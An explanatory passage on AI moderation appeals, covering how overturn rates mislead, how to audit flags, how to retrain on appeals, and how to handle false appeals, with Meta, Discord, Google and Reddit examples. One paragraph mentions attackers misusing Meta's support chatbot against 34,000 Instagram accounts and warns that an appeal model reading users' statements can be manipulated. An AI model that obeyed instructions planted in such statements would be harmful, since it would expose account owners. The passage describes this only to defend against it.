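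The 13% improvement is relative. If staff make 100 mistakes on a set of posts, the AI makes 87, and the people affected by those 87 still need an appeal. The figures don't show how many posts staff or the AI got wrong, or how the results vary by language and rule. The variation may be large. In an early test on sexual solicitation, Meta's AI cut mistakes by more than 60%, so the overall average of 13% probably includes rules where the AI does little better than people, or worse. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and that wrong decisions have become harder to fix.

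The reply also doesn't address the complaint about appeals. A tool that makes fewer mistakes on first review of posts may still be bad at finding the mistakes it does make. The figures also don't justify the five bans that the New York Times asked about, because Meta said its older tools had made those decisions. They may support replacing the older tools, but they don't show that the people those tools banned got a proper review.

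### Could a different AI decide the first appeal?

An AI could read the nurse's explanation and look at her photo within seconds, in time for Thursday's clinic. Speed matters with 165 million appeals in the EU alone, and human reviewers confirm many wrong flags too. But the AI deciding the appeal has to do well on the flags the first model got wrong, and its average accuracy doesn't measure this.

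Suppose that, out of 100,000 harmless posts, the first model wrongly flags 1,000 and the second would wrongly flag 870, or 13% fewer. If the models share 800 of these mistakes, appealing all 1,000 flags to the second model corrects 200, a correct-overturn rate of 20%. If they share only 100, it corrects 900, a rate of 90%, even though the second model is equally accurate in both cases.

A model from another company may still make the same mistakes. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation and support, and that it trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers often mistook harm-reduction advice for drug sales, both models could learn to do the same. The platform should therefore test the second model on flags from the first that are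 known to be right or wrong, and publish how often it overturns each kind.

The second model should also receive the user's statement and anything else the first model didn't process, but not the first verdict. Without this new material, an appeal is little more than the repeated automated check that the Oversight Board considers ineffective.

If an appeal model reads users' statements, attackers can use those statements to manipulate it. Constantin mentions that in May hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. The appeal model should treat everything the user writes as evidence and never as an instruction. It shouldn't be able to change passwords or contact details, and separate software should confirm who owns the account.

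The most important condition is that the AI may restore a post but may not finally reject an appeal. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 appealed flags are wrong, and the AI overturns 60% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones. It immediately restores 1,800 harmless posts and 350 that broke a rule. The other 7,850 appeals remain open to human review, so the number of human reviews falls by at most 22% unless some people drop their appeals. The main benefit is that 1,800 people get a quick correction.

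Human reviewers would then have a harder task, because only 1,200 of the 7,850 remaining flags are wrong (15% instead of 30%) and people tend to miss rare targets. If they still overturn 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, the two stages together correct 84% of the wrong flags, compared with 60% for people alone. The two stages also overturn about 15% of the right flags instead of 10%. The 84% figure would be lower if the AI had already corrected the easy mistakes, as it probably would have.

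Article 20 allows an AI to help with appeals but not to decide them alone. Read literally, this covers decisions to restore content as well as rejections, so qualified staff would have to supervise automatic restorations too, perhaps by setting limits and checking samples. It is uncertain whether sampling is enough "supervision". Rejections need closer review because the user loses the post or account, so a person should examine the evidence before the case closes. An AI could still restore banned accounts in clear cases, but other banned users should be able to reach a person without appealing again or paying for support.

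## What overturned flags reveal and how they correct the AI reviewer

Suppose an AI reviewer raises 100,000 flags and 10% of them are wrong. People appeal 20% of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones, and human reviewers decide every appeal correctly. That makes 2,000 appeals of wrong flags and 1,800 of right ones, so 53% of appeals succeed. Treating that figure as the AI reviewer's error rate would overstate the true rate about fivefold.

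The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed flags that human reviewers overturn. It depends on who appeals and how well the reviewers judge, as well as on the flags themselves:

overturn rate = (W × a + R × b) / (W + R)

Here W is the number of appeals against wrong flags, R is the number of appeals against right flags, a is the correct-overturn rate, and b is the wrong-overturn rate.

### Who appeals, and who gives up

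Changing the appeal form can substantially change the overturn rate. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment that randomly divided 880 people appealing bans from r/pics, a Reddit community for sharing pictures, into two groups. One group used the normal procedure, while the other had to fill in a form about their behaviour and the rule they had broken before moderators saw the appeal.

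| | Appeals submitted | Appeals moderators saw | Appeals granted | Share of seen appeals granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal procedure | 438 | 438 | 48 | 11% |
| With the form | 442 | 131 | 42 | 32% |

The form nearly tripled the success rate of appeals, although it had no effect on the original bans. Many of the successful appeals may have been against correct bans, because moderators also gave second chances to people who seemed to understand the rules.

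The form put off 91% of the people whose first message was toxic, but also 67% of everyone else. People whose first message resembled successful past appeals were more likely to finish. That is only partly reassuring, because the comparison relies on moderators' past decisions, so it can't identify deserving people whom moderators used to reject. The difference between 48 and 42 could be chance, but the results are also compatible with the form preventing about half of the appeals that would have succeeded. Atreja and colleagues didn't measure whether the form was harder for people whose first language isn't English, but they warn that it may have been. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, even though the ban message gave a reason.

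Most people never appeal. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions on Google Shopping in the first half of 2025. Google reversed 71% of the appealed actions it had finished reviewing. We can infer almost nothing from these figures about the actions users did not appeal.

### What a low overturn rate can hide

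A platform that overturns 10% of appealed flags might have an excellent AI reviewer, passive human reviewers or users who have given up on appeals. Each row of this table starts with 100,000 flags, and 2% of rightly flagged people appeal:

| Explanation | Flags that are wrong | Wrongly flagged people who appeal | Wrong / right flags overturned on appeal | Overturn rate | Wrong flags left standing |
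|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate flags | 1.1% | 20% | 100% / 0% | 10% | 880 |
| Passive reviewers | 10% | 20% | 18% / 1% | 10% | 9,640 |
| Discouraged appellants | 10% | 2% | 100% / 0% | 10% | 9,800 |

Reviewers may let flags stand because overturning one takes more work. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 e-commerce appeals and found that successful ones took substantially deeper investigation, averaging 4.9 actions. If a platform cuts the time for each appeal, its overturn rate may therefore fall even though its flags are no better.

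Changes in counting can also affect the reversal rate. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025, which show that YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints and the retailer SHEIN in 93.5%. Google's figures for the previous six months, which include advertisements, imply a rate of about 40% for YouTube. Between the two periods, the number of complaints rose from 2.2 million to 7 million. A change in what YouTube counts as a complaint could explain both the lower rate and the increase in complaints.

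### A minimum, but not an estimate

Overturned flags establish a minimum number of mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that every genuine reversal reflects a wrong removal, regardless of who chose to appeal. In the opening example, 2,000 successful appeals show that at least 2% of the flags were wrong. The true figure is 10%, so the minimum is far too low to serve as an estimate.

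The minimum is most useful when a platform has promised a level of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, imagine a platform that removes a million posts, promises that no more than 3% of the removals will be wrong, and reverses 47,000 of them. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were not real corrections, for example because staff restored posts out of goodwill. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method on a platform's records.

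The method can't show that a platform met its target, because a platform can reduce its reversals just by rejecting more appeals. EU law requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy, but Agarwal and colleagues note that it doesn't define accuracy. A platform could count every flag it hasn't overturned as correct. The AI reviewer in the opening example would then be "98% accurate", and refusing every appeal would raise this to 100%. Google reports this kind of figure for apps on Google Play, where successful appeals reversed fewer than 1% of automated actions.

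### Measurements that separate the explanations

The best way to estimate the share of flags that are wrong is a blind review of a random sample, with some unflagged items mixed in. If 10% of flags are wrong, a sample of 1,000 flags will usually produce an estimate within two percentage points of that figure.

Google similarly has people evaluate a random sample of users' contributions to Google Maps. They agreed with 88% of the automated decisions overall, but with only 72% in Maltese, compared with 94% in Greek and Norwegian. These figures include decisions to leave content up, so they don't measure the precision of the flags. Google listed no Maltese-language moderators for Maps, and if the evaluators relied on translation tools, some of the apparent errors may be the evaluators' own mistakes.

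The platform can measure how well human reviewers judge by planting flags with known answers. It should publish how often reviewers overturn wrong flags separately from how often they overturn correct ones, since an average of the two rates would depend on how many planted flags were wrong. It should also have people re-judge a sample of real appeals, both granted and rejected, without seeing the original outcome.

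To find people who are discouraged from appealing, the platform can check how many users appealed the flags that the random audit found to be wrong. Suppose English and Maltese each have 10,000 flags, of which 10% are wrong, but 20% of wrongly flagged English speakers appeal and only 4% of Maltese speakers do. Even if it decides every appeal correctly, the platform restores 200 English posts and 40 Maltese ones. Engineers who looked only at overturned flags would think that Maltese needed less attention. The platform can also compare new and old accounts, or people who do and don't use a screen reader, if users agree to provide that information. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend publishing the share of removals that people are allowed to appeal.

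Platforms should separately measure how long restoration takes, from the flag until they have removed all its consequences. They should report the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median. Google reports a median time of less than a day to handle a complaint on most of its services, but it counts from the complaint. If someone takes three weeks to find the appeal form, the figure leaves out those three weeks without the post.

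### From one overturned flag to all the others

After the platform restores the nurse's naloxone post and removes any penalty, it should search for other posts that the AI reviewer removed for the same reason, such as posts mentioning naloxone that it flagged under rule 7.2.

How to correct those posts depends on how many of the flags were wrong. Restoring all of them at once does less harm than leaving them down if

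share that are wrong × C_false > share that are right × C_miss

where C_false is the cost of a wrong flag and C_miss the cost of a missed violation. If a check of 100 similar removals finds 85 wrong flags, bulk restoration makes sense as long as a miss is less than 85/15, or about 5.7, times as harmful as a wrong flag. Otherwise people should recheck the posts individually, starting with those that led to account bans.

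The platform also has to correct whatever caused the mistake. If the AI reviewer didn't process the photo, the platform should supply it. If the reviewer misunderstood the rule, the platform could add to its instructions that giving a medicine away is not an offer to sell it. Raising the threshold is usually a poor fix for this kind of mistake, because it would also let through real drug sales with the same score. Before making any change, the platform should test it on saved flags known to be right or wrong, to see how many real violations the change would miss.

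In July 2026, the chat platform Discord had to make a bulk correction like this. Its safety system, which compares uploads with known harmful material, had mistaken harmless images for matches. Discord intended the system to pause a user's uploads while staff checked the match. According to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, a bug banned users' accounts instead, and the bans remained even after staff had cleared the accounts. This affected about 8,200 accounts from May onwards, and another 200 in a single weekend because of grid-like images such as chessboards and Minecraft screenshots.

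Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that Discord noticed the problem only after that weekend. It then lifted all the bans together. Staff had already cleared the accounts, so lifting the bans carried little risk and there was no reason to wait for appeals. Discord says it has unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that users dispute this in a note on Discord's announcement.

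Discord's staff had overturned the flags correctly, so their correct-overturn rate could have been high while thousands of people remained locked out. A daily list of accounts that staff had cleared but the system still banned would have exposed the bug in May. Fixing the bug doesn't stop the system from mistaking a chessboard for harmful material, so unless Discord also improves the matching, it will keep pausing the uploads of people who post such images.

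A platform should record bulk corrections separately from successful appeals. Agarwal and colleagues warn that logs often mix the two, which would make one large bug look like a rise in successful appeals.

### Why retraining on appeals can mislead

Overturned flags can help train the AI reviewer because they come with the right answer, but appeals are an unrepresentative source of human decisions. Companies do use human decisions for training. Google, for example, says that manual reviews of advertisements and apps help build training data for its models.

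In the opening example, people appealed 3,800 flags, and 53% of those flags were wrong. A model trained only on these cases would learn that a flagged post is more likely than not to be harmless. Treating the other 96,200 flags as correct because nobody appealed them would mislabel the 8,000 that are wrong, about four for every wrong flag that an appeal corrected. Appeals by flagged people also provide no examples of violations that the AI reviewer missed.

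Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also arises with bail, where a court must release a defendant to learn whether they would commit another crime. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't solve it.

A standard correction gives more weight to cases that were less likely to enter the data. If the platform knew the separate appeal rates for wrong and right flags, it could count each appeal against a wrong flag five times and each appeal against a right flag 50 times, which would recover the original 10,000 wrong flags and 90,000 right ones. But the platform knows only that people appealed 3.8% of all flags. Counting every appeal 26 times would leave the share of wrong flags at 53%.

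Adjusting for language or account age helps only under strong assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out for selectively labelled data in general. For appeals, they require that every kind of case has some chance of being appealed, and that among similar cases, whether someone appeals is unrelated to whether the flag was wrong. The second is implausible because people often know whether they broke the rule.

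Random audits avoid this difficulty because the platform chooses the sample and so knows the weights. It could keep all 3,800 appealed cases and have people judge a random sample of 1,000 from the other 96,200. They would find about 83 wrong flags, and since each sampled case represents 96.2 cases, that implies about 8,000 wrong flags. Adding the 2,000 from appeals gives the correct total of 10,000. The platform can also use these weights in training, along with a random sample of unflagged posts.

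The people who provide the labels must not see the flag. If the reviewers who decide appeals overturn only 60% of wrong flags, 800 of the 2,000 wrong flags that people contested will enter the training data labeled as correct. The AI reviewer would then train on its own mistakes as though people had independently confirmed them.

Some systems consult past cases instead of retraining, so corrections take effect faster, but wrong decisions can also spread. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a DeepSeek model decided fictional requests after seeing three similar cases and their outcomes. Wrong outcomes in the stored cases could change its decisions. Having a model decide the stored cases again without seeing their recorded outcomes removed most of this effect but introduced new errors. Hiding the outcomes instead worked about as well when the errors were random,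 but less well when they were targeted.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system with human checks on its library of past cases. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases, and a random 10% of their labels in each round went through double-blind review. New cases wait in a temporary store until moderators have audited a sample, and batches that fail the audit stay there for correction. When the policy changes, moderators find and update the affected cases. An overturned flag could enter such a library within days, but only after somebody checked that the decision to overturn it was sound.

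### False appeals

People who break the rules can also appeal, and an organised group can do so in bulk. Suppose a network of drug sellers files 10,000 appeals against correct flags. If human reviewers overturn 10% of them, the network gets 1,000 posts back. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, the extra appeals would reduce the overturn rate in the opening example from 53% to 14%, and honest users would wait longer. Any wrongly restored posts that enter the training data would also teach the AI reviewer to let similar posts through.

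Platforms can respond by limiting who may appeal. Google Maps doesn't allow repeat complaints, and in the first half of 2025 Google Shopping suspended 40,355 users from complaining because they had repeatedly filed clearly unfounded complaints. Kieran Maynard counts more than 1.6 million such suspensions across the largest platforms in the following six months, nearly all at YouTube. In its earlier report, Google said YouTube didn't restrict complaints at all, so either YouTube's policy or the way of counting must have changed.

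A suspension also prevents someone from contesting a later flag that is wrong. Losing several appeals doesn't prove bad faith, especially if the human reviewers are passive. It is safer to move suspicious appeals to a slower queue, decide near-identical ones together, and keep their outcomes out of the training data until a blind audit has checked a sample. This takes more staff time than a suspension, and an honest person who used a popular template could end up in the slow queue.

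### Exceptions that grow too broad

If an engineer responded to the nurse's appeal by telling the AI reviewer to ignore every post that mentions naloxone, drug sellers would soon add the word to their captions. A *narrow scope* prevents this. The exception could cover only posts that offer free naloxone and identify a health service, and the rule would still apply to everything else in those posts. *Case as Judge* limits past cases in a comparable way, giving each its own threshold for how similar a new post must be before the case counts. Some wrong flags will continue under a narrow exception, such as when a volunteer loses a post for offering kits without naming a clinic.

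An *expiry date* limits the damage from an exception that nobody remembers. The naloxone exception might lapse after six months unless somebody reviews a sample of the posts it has allowed and renews it. An event can be a better trigger than a date, so an agent's permission to use a test server could end when the server's purpose changes. Every expiry creates review work, though, and if the person responsible is on holiday, the AI reviewer will start removing the clinic's posts again. A warning two weeks before the date would help.

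*Logging* means recording who created each exception, why, and which items it has allowed. An exception that stops flags also stops the appeals and audits that depend on them, which makes its errors harder to measure. The AI reviewer should therefore keep judging the excepted posts without acting on them, so that people can check a sample. If an exception allows 500 posts a month and 10 of 50 sampled posts are drug sales, it is probably letting through about 100 sales a month. The platform has to pay somebody to read the samples. It also has to restrict access to the log and delete old entries, because the log may contain sensitive details about people's health or work.
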